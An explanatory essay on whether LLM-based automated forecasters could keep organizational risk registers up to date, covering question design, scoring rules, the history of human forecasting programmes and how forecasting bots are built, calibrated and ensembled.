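# Can Automated Forecasters Sustain Continuous Risk Monitoring in Organizations?

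## What continuous risk forecasting is and how forecasts are scored

Continuous risk monitoring means keeping a list of questions about what could go wrong, assigning a probability to each one, and revising those probabilities on a regular schedule for as long as the risk lasts. A health agency can do this for epidemics, and an AI company can do it for thefts of its models. Much of what researchers know about doing it well comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers assigned probabilities to hundreds of questions about world politics, and the organizers compared their forecasts with what happened.

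An automated forecaster is a system built on one or more large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that researches a question and returns a probability without human involvement. On some standard tests, such systems now do about as well as top human forecasters. Forecasting programmes that rely on people tend to lose participants, so software might keep a risk list current where a panel of volunteers would not. Whether it could do so inside AI companies and governments depends on its accuracy, who writes the questions, what the system costs to run and whether anyone acts on the forecasts.

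Continuous risk forecasting uses numerical probabilities because verbal ones are too vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A risk memo that relies on such phrases can hardly turn out wrong, so readers can't use it to judge how well its author forecasts.

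### A risk question written out in full

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Resolution is the moment the answer becomes known and forecasters can get their scores. An AI company could build such a question on SB 53, a California law that obliges developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives as examples harm from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and harm from loss of control of an AI agent. The question might read:

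> Will a critical safety incident, as SB 53 defines the term on 1 January 2027, occur at the company between 1 January and 30 June 2027? The question resolves Yes if the company's register of legal filings shows, by the end of 15 July 2027, a report to the Office of Emergency Services about an incident dated within that period. A report does not count if the company has withdrawn it as a false alarm by then. If the register is missing or incomplete, the general counsel decides the resolution in a written statement. In every other case the question resolves No.

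The event and its minimum severity come from the legal definition, the deadline is 30 June, and the outcome is determined by checking the register. The question allows an extra fortnight because the law gives 15 days for a report, so an incident on 29 June might not appear in the register until July. Severity needs to be defined as carefully as the date. The same law shortens the reporting time to 24 hours where there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and an analysis by the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A forecaster could reasonably give very different probabilities for these three levels. If the question refers only to "a serious AI incident", each forecaster will choose a level without stating it.

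The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform with more than 11,000 resolved questions, similarly call for defined terms, an authoritative source, a fallback if that source disappears, and rules for edge cases. Metaculus also applies a "Clairvoyance Test", which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could truly see the future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is unlikely to pass, because nobody has settled what would count. The guidelines suggest replacing such a theme with several narrow, testable questions, so one vague worry on a risk register can become five or six entries.

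The choice of source alone can decide the answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. The company's question has a similar weakness, since an incident that no one at the company notices will also count as No. A regulator asking about the whole industry cannot see private registers. The yearly report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That report could settle a question about how many incidents the office reviewed, but probably not one about a particular company.

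Even experienced question writers get this wrong fairly often. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, meaning that they close without a valid answer.

### From a single assessment to a standing programme

Suppose the company's risk team studies the question in January and settles on 20%. A one-off assessment would end there. But by April that number is too high if the event hasn't happened. If the risk is spread evenly over the six months, a 20% chance at the start implies about 11% after three months without the event, and about 4% with one month left. News will also change the estimate. Someone has to keep revising it and, when the question resolves, look up the answer, score the forecasts and write a replacement question. A standing programme repeats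 this cycle for as long as the organization cares about the risk.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the IARPA tournament, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. IARPA released four or five new questions roughly every week, and questions stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could revise their forecasts at any time, and each forecast stood until it was changed.

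The running example is a hypothetical organization that keeps 100 risk questions open at all times. If its questions last as long as IARPA's did, the whole list turns over about 3.2 times a year, so staff must write and resolve about 320 questions a year, or six a week. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question for careful resolution with AI assistance, and at that rate resolving 320 questions takes about 70 hours a year. Revising forecasts takes much longer. A forecaster who reviews every open question weekly makes 5,200 judgments a year, which takes more than 430 hours even at five minutes each. Year-long questions would reduce the writing to 100 new questions a year, but the organization would wait longer to find out whether its forecasts are any good.

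### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure of accuracy, and the official one in the IARPA tournament, is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A programme averages this over its questions, and lower is better. A 20% forecast of a safety incident scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the incident occurs and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

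Neither result shows whether 20% was a sensible number, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Over many questions, though, forecasters score best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. The last column below gives the average score a forecaster should expect when the real chance is 20%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
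|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Honest forecasts get the best expected score at every probability, not just at 20%. If the forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some plausible rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, and higher is better. For the question "Will I roll a 6 on this fair die?", an honest 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a false 5% scores 0.80. A risk team rewarded under such a rule would have an incentive to understate any risk it considered less likely than not.

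A Brier score also has to be compared with a baseline. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, but that is a weak baseline for a risk list, where most of the feared events never happen. A more useful one is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If two of ten comparable companies had a reportable incident in the last half-year, the base rate for the example question is 20%, and a forecaster needs a reason to depart from it. Across all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the base rate for Yes is roughly 30%, according to Bosse and colleagues. On a list where only 5% of the events occur, someone who forecasts 5% for every entry will score 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular risk.

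Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Moore and colleagues found that volunteers in the IARPA tournament were well calibrated overall. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. They did worse when they were completely certain, and were right only 84% of the time. A risk team also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do occur. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

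Both qualities take time to assess. If the 100-question organization assigns a 10% probability to each of 40 questions that resolve in a year, it should expect four of those events to happen, and anything from two to six would be unsurprising.

### Comparing forecasters

Automated forecasters are usually compared with two groups of people, superforecasters and Pro Forecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the IARPA contest, first identified them by taking the top 2% of its forecasters each year and placing them in elite teams. Some experts predicted that these forecasters had been lucky and would fall back toward the average, but Tetlock and colleagues report no such decline from one year to the next. Pro Forecasters are experienced forecasters whom Metaculus hires as its own benchmark,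 usually in a panel of ten. In July 2026 Metaculus reported that each Pro had forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, with a median of more than 900. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects to treating the groups as interchangeable. His company, Good Judgment, certifies superforecasters and regards their method as a specific, team-based process. His caution seems fair, since matching one group doesn't show that a machine can match the other.

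Metaculus compares its Pros with automated forecasters, which tournament organizers call bots, by a logarithmic rule. The building block is

log score = ln(P(outcome))

which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The platform's Peer score is 100 times the average gap between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's. With a single opponent this becomes the head-to-head score:

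head-to-head score = 100 × ln(P_bot(outcome) / P_Pro(outcome))

A score of zero means the bots and the Pros were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give the safety incident a 20% chance and the Pros give it 10%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.20/0.10), or +69, if it happens and 100 × ln(0.80/0.90), or −12, if it does not. An average of −20 over many questions means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Metaculus reported an average of −1.25 for spring 2026.

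The logarithm matters most at the low probabilities typical of severe risks. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.3 if it does. The Brier score changes little even when the event happens, from 0.980 to 0.998. An organization concerned about rare disasters should probably use both scores, since the Brier score alone gives little extra penalty to a forecaster who all but rules out an event that then happens.

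A question of the form "Will this happen before the deadline?" can resolve early only as Yes. If a programme averages daily scores over only the days a question was open, a forecaster can exploit this by starting with a very high probability. That forecast determines the whole average if the event happens right away, but counts for only one week in fifty-two if it doesn't. In an example from Metaculus, an event has a 20% chance of happening in the first week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. On a scale where higher is better, an honest forecaster can expect 36 points and one who opens at 99% can expect 68. Metaculus therefore averages scores until the scheduled closing date and enters zero for the days after an early resolution. With this correction, the honest forecaster can expect 56 points and the other 48. The 100-question organization needs the same correction because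 nearly every entry on a risk list is about whether something will happen before a deadline.

### Four tests of sustainability

A programme that runs well for one quarter has not shown much. For the 100-question organization, "sustainable" means passing four tests.

1. The organization can keep up the labour. It still writes and resolves some 320 questions in the third year, and the weekly revisions still happen when the people who started the programme have moved on.
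2. Accuracy holds over time. Raw scores are a poor guide here, because the mix of questions changes from year to year and some years are easier than others. The forecasts have to go on beating the base rate, or matching a human panel, on the same questions.
3. The cost is bearable. That covers staff time as well as software, and the real trial is a budget review after a year in which none of the listed risks came true.
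4. Someone uses the output. A named person with authority receives the probabilities and might act differently if one of them moved. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argues for starting with questions that policymakers care about instead of with the research literature. One programme with such a reader was a seasonal forecast of respiratory disease, for which Metaculus had its Pros update their numbers through the season and sent monthly reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

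## Why human forecasting programmes are hard to keep going

"Forecaster fatigue" can refer to three separate problems. A person's judgment may get worse during a long forecasting session, forecasters may drop out over months, or the organization may lose interest in the forecasts even while people keep making accurate ones. Each problem needs its own remedy, and automating the forecasts does not solve all three.

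### Tired judgment

The most direct evidence that forecasters get worse during a day comes from finance. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) studied 386,924 forecasts of companies' annual earnings per share that stock analysts issued between 2002 and 2015. Analysts often issue forecasts for several companies in one day, and the researchers could check each forecast against the earnings the company later published. They compared each forecast's error with the median error of all analysts covering the same company within 90 days, so that they wouldn't mistake the difficulty of predicting a company's earnings for fatigue.

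By this measure, the second forecast of the day was on average 18.5% less accurate than the first. Analysts also took more shortcuts. The probability of herding, meaning moving from one's own previous forecast toward the consensus, rose by 2.3 percentage points, or 8.27%. The probability of reissuing an old forecast rose by 6.4 percentage points, or 11.1%.

The 18.5% figure is a raw comparison, so it partly reflects differences between analysts and between days. When Hirshleifer and colleagues compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, accuracy fell by 0.067 standard deviations for each one-unit rise in a logarithmic count of earlier forecasts, roughly the step from the first forecast to the third. That implies a drop of about 0.05 between the first and second forecasts, around half the raw gap of 0.089. The results held when the researchers removed forecasts that followed an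 earnings announcement, but the researchers could not entirely rule out that analysts start the day with the companies they know most about.

Evidence of decision fatigue in other professions is weaker. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied Swedish nurses who assess patients by telephone, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They compared nurses who had been working since the morning with colleagues who had just started, during the hours when the two shifts overlap, and compared calls before and after breaks. Tired nurses were no more likely to fall back on their most common rating or to rate cases as more urgent. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by more than 22 to 1. Andersson and colleagues argue that most earlier studies analysed existing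 records without first committing to a hypothesis, which makes it easy to find a pattern and explain it afterwards. The analyst study also used existing records.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, brought together 82 studies. Only 45% of the tests in them showed a significant effect, according to The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?*

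It seems reasonable to expect some loss of quality in a long forecasting session, but the analyst data can't support a precise estimate for a risk team. The analysts averaged only 1.3 forecasts on the days they issued any, so their records are weak evidence of how someone would perform when working through 100 risk questions in an afternoon. They also predicted earnings in dollars, not the probability of rare events.

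Reissuing last week's forecasts unchanged is the shortcut that should worry a risk team most. Even when there is no news, most probabilities on a risk list should fall as their deadlines approach. A team can reduce the problem with little effort by spreading the list over five days, at 20 questions a day, and by having its software flag forecasts that haven't changed for a month.

### Forecasters who leave

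Attrition, the loss of participants over time, is harder to fix with better scheduling. Czech Priorities, a non-profit, worked with Metaculus on a tournament called "Forecasting for Policy" (FORPOL). Czech Priorities recruited 15 partner institutions, mostly Czech ministries and other public bodies, and agreed questions with them on subjects such as housing for Ukrainian refugees and the demand for teachers. An average of 100 forecasters spent three weeks discussing the two to four questions on each subject and forecasting the answers.

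Over six months, the number of people active in FORPOL each week fell from about 160 to about 40. At a constant rate, that means losing about a fifth of the remaining forecasters every month, which would leave about ten after another six months. The decline would probably slow down, since the people who stay longest tend to be the keenest. But the organizers noticed a similar fall in a tournament run by the Salem Center, so FORPOL's decline may not have been unusual.

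The organizers blame the length of the tournament, the complexity of many questions, and the fact that some questions would not resolve in time for anyone to earn a reward for accuracy. A risk list has all three features. They also found that the forecasts with the most practical impact often concerned very specific indicators, which required research that put many people off. Money did little to motivate the best forecasters. The explicit reward that best kept most participants involved was a prize every three weeks for the most informative written explanations. These are the organizers' impressions, since they did not run a version of FORPOL with shorter or easier questions for comparison.

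Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also struggled to keep people involved in a year-long forecasting challenge for the general public. About 85% of participants had never forecast before. Activity tended to peak when the media covered the challenge, and few individuals kept going for long. Older participants typically answered seven or eight questions and updated their estimates often, while other groups took part intermittently. Nesta had planned to test whether a team's gender balance affected its accuracy, but participation was too inconsistent to provide enough data. If activity in a risk programme followed the news in the same way, forecasts would become outdated in quiet periods, when an early warning would be most useful.

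Attrition aside, some questions never attract enough forecasters. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, questions older than six months have drawn an average of 159 forecasters and 472 forecasts, or about three forecasts per person over the life of a question. The site's question *When will the UK officially announce that it has resumed talks*, about trade negotiations with Israel, drew 42 forecasters.

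Questions about AI risk can attract very few forecasters. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) asks when OpenAI will announce that a model has reached the company's "High" and "Critical" risk levels. Months after opening on 1 July 2025, the question about AI self-improvement had 42 forecasters, but the questions about cybersecurity and about biological and chemical risks had one each. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which concerns a high level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, had three.

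When only one person forecasts, there are no other estimates to average out their errors. The page still displays an exact date, such as 20 April 2026 for OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a consensus. The OpenAI questions stay open until 2041, so anyone who answers may wait up to 15 years for a score, which is a likely reason so few people volunteer.

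### The hours behind a 100-question list

An organization could avoid relying on volunteers by making forecasting part of somebody's job. Suppose ten employees update all 100 questions in the running example every week and spend ten minutes on each forecast:

10 people × 100 questions × 52 weeks × 10 minutes = 520,000 minutes

That comes to about 8,700 hours a year, or the work of roughly five full-time employees at 1,750 hours each. Each panel member would spend nearly 17 hours a week on it, not counting the time needed to write and resolve questions.

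The volunteers in the IARPA tournament made an average of about 173 forecasts each over three years. This schedule requires that many in less than two weeks. The ten minutes per forecast is an assumption. Machine assistance might reduce the time, but a forecaster who has to check the news, reconsider the base rate and write a sentence of explanation could easily need longer.

Cheaper arrangements are possible:

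| Arrangement | Forecasts a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people per question, weekly | 52,000 | 8,667 |
| Three people per question, weekly | 15,600 | 2,600 |
| Ten people per question, monthly | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Three people per question, monthly | 3,600 | 600 |

The least demanding option in the table takes about a third of one employee's time, but each probability could be four weeks out of date, and one person's bad guess would carry much more weight. This may be acceptable for slow-moving risks, but it would be a poor way to watch for the theft of an AI model.

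Spreading the work over a larger group reduces each person's load but exposes the programme to attrition. If 200 volunteers share the ten weekly forecasts on each question, each makes five, which takes 50 minutes. If three-quarters of them leave, as in FORPOL, the remaining 50 must make 20 forecasts each and spend more than three hours a week. Some of them will presumably leave too. To address this, Czech Priorities planned to use tournaments with attractive, short-term questions to find talented people, and then have a standing team of more than 30 proven forecasters answer the harder policy questions. Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, instead pays a small team.

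### The US Intelligence Community Prediction Market

The US Intelligence Community Prediction Market closed even though it had thousands of participants and produced accurate forecasts. IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched it in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 implies about a 60% chance of the event. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

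*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) traces the history of the US intelligence community's prediction market. The market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and later research found these more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates ever cited its output.

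The market never found a lasting "transition partner", an office that would take it over from the researchers and work its forecasts into regular analysis. The National Intelligence Council took on this role at first, then handed the market back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mandate to research and develop new techniques, and funding expired in 2020. IARPA's public tournament produced more accurate forecasts than the market, using a method that is easier to use. Analysts received the tournament's training module, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put its forecasts into finished reports.

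The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these platforms, with a median of 12 years in government, and asked how a forecasting initiative could get past the research stage and become permanent. They sorted the answers into five explanations for the failure. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, and not knowing how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Only 8% said that the platforms were hard to use, and 8% that their methods were hard to understand.

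"Bureaucratic politics" covered several complaints. Analysts earned no professional credit for using the market, and some had reason to avoid it because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's and recorded who had been wrong. No agency had the job of introducing such tools across the whole intelligence community, and one interviewee said that in government, no one takes responsibility for a job that everyone shares.

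The complaints about lack of interest are more awkward for people who believe in forecasting. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another, who had worked as an analyst, thought the market was for bored people without an actual job. A third said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the platforms did not systematically compile.

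Many interviewees thought the programmes needed a senior official to champion the forecasts, preferably one with a budget. Analysts would have a reason to cite the forecasts if such an official read them. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and to explain any disagreement with it. Others expected analysts to treat that rule as a formality.

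The percentages for the three leading explanations represent 15, 14 and 12 people, so their order means little. Samotin and colleagues found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and collected their opinions about causes. People who had put effort into forecasting may have found it easier to blame the bureaucracy than to consider whether the product was useful. The market's history doesn't depend on these opinions, though. Two organizations declined to run it, and very few reports cited it.

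Other American programmes have been short-lived too. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 that started between 1994 and 2021. Twelve of them have ended, counting the 11 with a shutdown year in the paper's table and the prediction market, which has none listed. Many were research projects, so their ending is not in itself a failure. But Ciocca and colleagues say that some had no clear user in mind and put too little effort into communicating with users. In December 2024, four years after the market lost its funding, FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to set up a crowd-forecasting programme.

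### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, and it grew. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use only public information to forecast such things as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the extent of Arctic sea ice, and the site ranks them by accuracy. After a year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Two years later there were 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that had agreed to post the same science and technology questions as Cosmic Bazaar and compare the results.

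The office of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which is responsible for intelligence analysis, runs Cosmic Bazaar. The American market, by contrast, ended up with a research agency that had no mandate to keep it. This fits what the American interviewees said about institutional homes, but two programmes are too few to show that ownership made the difference.

Ciocca and colleagues describe Cosmic Bazaar as a success, but they were writing only two years after it opened. It was also less active than its headcount suggests. In 2021 about 200 people forecast regularly each month, on 30 to 40 open questions. Even if those 200 had made every forecast in the first year, they would have averaged about four each a month, far too few to review every open question weekly. The published numbers also don't show how often a forecast reached a minister or changed a decision. The American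 market had more than twice as many participants as Cosmic Bazaar had in 2023, but few people read the market's results. Cosmic Bazaar shows that a government can recruit forecasters and find a place for their work, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it has solved the problem of getting forecasts used.

### The case against internal tournaments

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, often hears from leaders who are enthusiastic about forecasting, but he nearly always advises them against setting up a tournament. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he suspects that the forecasting community flatters itself by blaming politics and ignorance when tournaments fail.

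His main argument is that a tournament is a game and needs players. Players want clear, fair questions with firm rules, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. The organization wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea, and what to do. The two overlap somewhat, but writing questions to keep the players happy makes them less relevant to the organization's concerns, so a programme can become less useful even as it becomes more accurate.

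Story also objects that a tournament may miss a danger nobody thought to ask about. Story puts the normal cost at six figures or more, including the platform, a project leader, prizes and the time spent writing questions, and adds that few people enjoy forecasting. A firm with 100,000 employees needs only its 100 or so most interested people to take part, but a smaller firm may not have enough interested people.

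He does think tournaments are useful when people have strong incentives to mislead, as in a disease outbreak, and for finding good forecasters. But he recommends something closer to a briefing, in which a panel of well-calibrated forecasters explores one large topic through many smaller questions and written comments. The Swift Centre, where he works, offers this kind of analysis, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, much of his argument matches what tournament organizers have found.

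Czech Priorities concede that fewer policy questions suit forecasting than they had expected, and their plan to use tournaments mainly for recruitment is close to what Story suggests. But they also produced a useful forecast. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their forecasters' estimates became two scenarios, in which 300,000 and 500,000 refugees arrived in the Czech Republic. Widely circulated estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands by the end of the year, and the actual number was more than 430,000. Several ministries used a study based on the scenarios to design support for housing, education and employment. We don't know what the ministries would have done without it, but the forecast fed into work already under way, and Czech Priorities now regard that connection to existing work as essential.

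The organizers of public-sector platforms also reject the idea that narrow questions are useless. Adam Russell of INFER says in an announcement that its platform and Cosmic Bazaar have had a positive impact on policy and decision-making, but the announcement gives no examples. Ciocca and colleagues argue that a change in the probability of an event such as a North Korean nuclear test can give officials early warning and direct their attention to the risk, even if the question is narrower than their real concern. This is a fair answer to part of Story's argument, but it works only for risks that somebody has already listed, and only if people keep updating their forecasts.

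### What software could take over

Fatigue is the easiest of these problems for automation to remove. An automated forecaster can start each question afresh, so its hundredth forecast of the day need not be any worse than its first. It could still make errors unrelated to fatigue, such as staying too close to a previous forecast or to other people's.

Automation could also remove most of the attrition. Making 52,000 forecasts a year would mean paying for computing instead of giving ten people a second job. Software would keep forecasting even when a question is dull or won't resolve until 2041, so Story's complaint about players would matter much less. An organization could replace one entertaining question about a missile test with 15 tedious ones about fuel deliveries and troop movements. The questions would still need firm rules so that the answers could be scored, and somebody would still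 have to think of the right questions.

Staff turnover would still be a problem if the forecasts were automated. The 100-question organization has to write and resolve about six questions a week, and if one employee does all of it, the programme may end when that person changes jobs. Automation makes this easier to overlook, because new probabilities will keep appearing for some time after the questions have stopped matching the organization's risks.

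The American prediction market failed through loss of interest, despite having plenty of forecasts and a good record, so a cheaper supply of accurate forecasts would probably not have saved it. Automation might help a little, because a system that writes out its reasoning could satisfy readers who found bare probabilities hard to interpret, and a small budget is easier to defend after a quiet year. But automation could also weaken interest, since employees who take part in a tournament know that it exists and have a reason to look at the results. One of the American interviewees thought that analysts would start including crowd forecasts once a senior reader said, "I need to see the crowdsource box", and automated forecasts would also need a senior reader to ask for them.

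## How an automated forecaster works and what it costs to run

An automated forecaster consists of a language model and a program around it, which developers call a scaffold. The program, which can be quite short, fetches news, asks the model for a probability several times and combines the answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 65 bots that the platform runs in its tournaments for automated forecasters, where they compete with other people's bots. Each of the 65 generally searches the internet, puts the findings into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five forecasts. The best of them came 18th out of 173 bots in spring 2026, so this simple design is a reasonable place for an organization to start.

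### One question through the system

Some automated forecasters break a question into smaller ones before searching for information. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, had the top system in July 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system begins by generating sub-questions and search queries. In the earlier example, the question was whether an AI company will have a critical safety incident, as California law defines one, between January and June 2027. The sub-questions and queries might cover how many comparable companies have reported incidents, how the state has interpreted the definition, and whether the company plans to release a new model before June.

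Cassi's system then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Dates can cause errors at this stage. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had won prizes with forecasting bots. One had seen a model misread a question because it treated an upcoming 25 May as a date in a previous year.

GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several kinds of research at once, using the news service AskNews, the search company Perplexity and OpenAI's GPT-5 with web search. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the question and has a model read them. This description comes from the bot's maker by way of Metaculus, which doesn't claim that any one part explains the win.

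Good research can involve inferring an answer from indirect evidence. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues about a question on the number of "Freedom Cities" shown on a website. The bot took an image of the page, counted 29 dots on a map and found that the text dated from 2022. It then found on LinkedIn that the author had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. It rated a recent update very unlikely and gave 29 a 90% probability.

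A risk team's forecasting program can't find the company's register of legal filings on the web. Unless someone connects the program to internal incident logs, it has to forecast from public information, such as news reports.

Next, the model turns the research into a probability. In its template prompt, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and gives it the question, background, resolution rules, a news summary and today's date. Before ending its reply with a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and another that leads to Yes. Metaculus also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

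In April 2027, the model might write that about three months remain and that the status quo is no report. A plausible scenario for No is that the company's releases go smoothly, and one for Yes is that an intruder gains access to its model weights. The advice about the status quo suits a risk list, but it might also make the system slow to recognize a real change. The template also states as a fact that the resolution criteria have not yet been met, so a person or program has to check the register before every run.

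The system then combines the several probabilities into one. A program can take the median, but Cassi has another language model analyse the reasoning behind the forecasts and produce the final number. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a similar "supervisor agent" that reconciles conflicting forecasts before a statistical correction.

The last step is to check the output. GreeneiBot2 tests each forecast against the platform's rules, which should catch a missing or impossible number but can miss an error in a correctly formatted forecast. One builder's bot was almost certain that Google's stock would rise above a given price because it had found that the stock had been above that price in the past. Another builder, whose worst failure came from a misread foreign-language website, has since added a separate fact-checking module.

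### Training on resolved questions

The most direct way to learn from past questions is to retrain the model. The model answers each question several times, and once the outcome is known, training makes it more likely to reason as it did in the answers that came closest to the truth. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* on two small models with 14 billion parameters each. They ranked pairs of each model's answers by distance from the real outcome and trained the model on the rankings. Accuracy rose by 7–10%, which brought the models level with GPT-4o, which is much larger. A control model trained on randomized outcomes did not show the same gain, so the improvement came from the real outcomes and not just from extra training.

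A cheaper method leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling, a common version, converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits two numbers, a and b, to past results:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

If a is 0 and b is 1.3, a forecast of 20% becomes 14% and one of 5% becomes 2%. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is a useful gain for almost no computation, but it depends on the correction suiting the questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, and a correction fitted to them could easily be wrong for a risk list where 5% resolve Yes. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers, bots that mathematically pushed their forecasts toward 0% or 100% tended to score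 lower than others, though the link was not statistically significant.

The 100-question organization would struggle to do any of this with its own data. If 5% of its 320 questions a year resolve Yes, it gets only 16 Yes examples a year. It would probably have to buy a system trained on a much larger set of questions and use its own results to check that system.

Developers also test on resolved questions, because waiting for new questions to resolve is slow. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company did most of the work on its bot, which was then leading a live tournament, using a benchmark of resolved questions. However, the bot may find the answers online. One builder interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues restricted searches to old articles but still found leaks, because a publisher had edited an article after the event and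 the search provider had kept the original date. FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the authoritative test.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

An ensemble combines several forecasts of one question into a single number. Suppose five runs on the safety incident return 12%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 48%. The mean is 23% and the median is 18%. The median is the better choice if the 48% came from a run that mistook an old leak for a new one. But if that run was the only one to find a genuine report of a break-in, taking the median discards the most important evidence. This is a reason to have a supervising model or a person read the reasoning behind the outlier.

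Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. It does much less for errors that the forecasters share. If every forecaster has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows the result when a single forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points.

| Forecasts averaged | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
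|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
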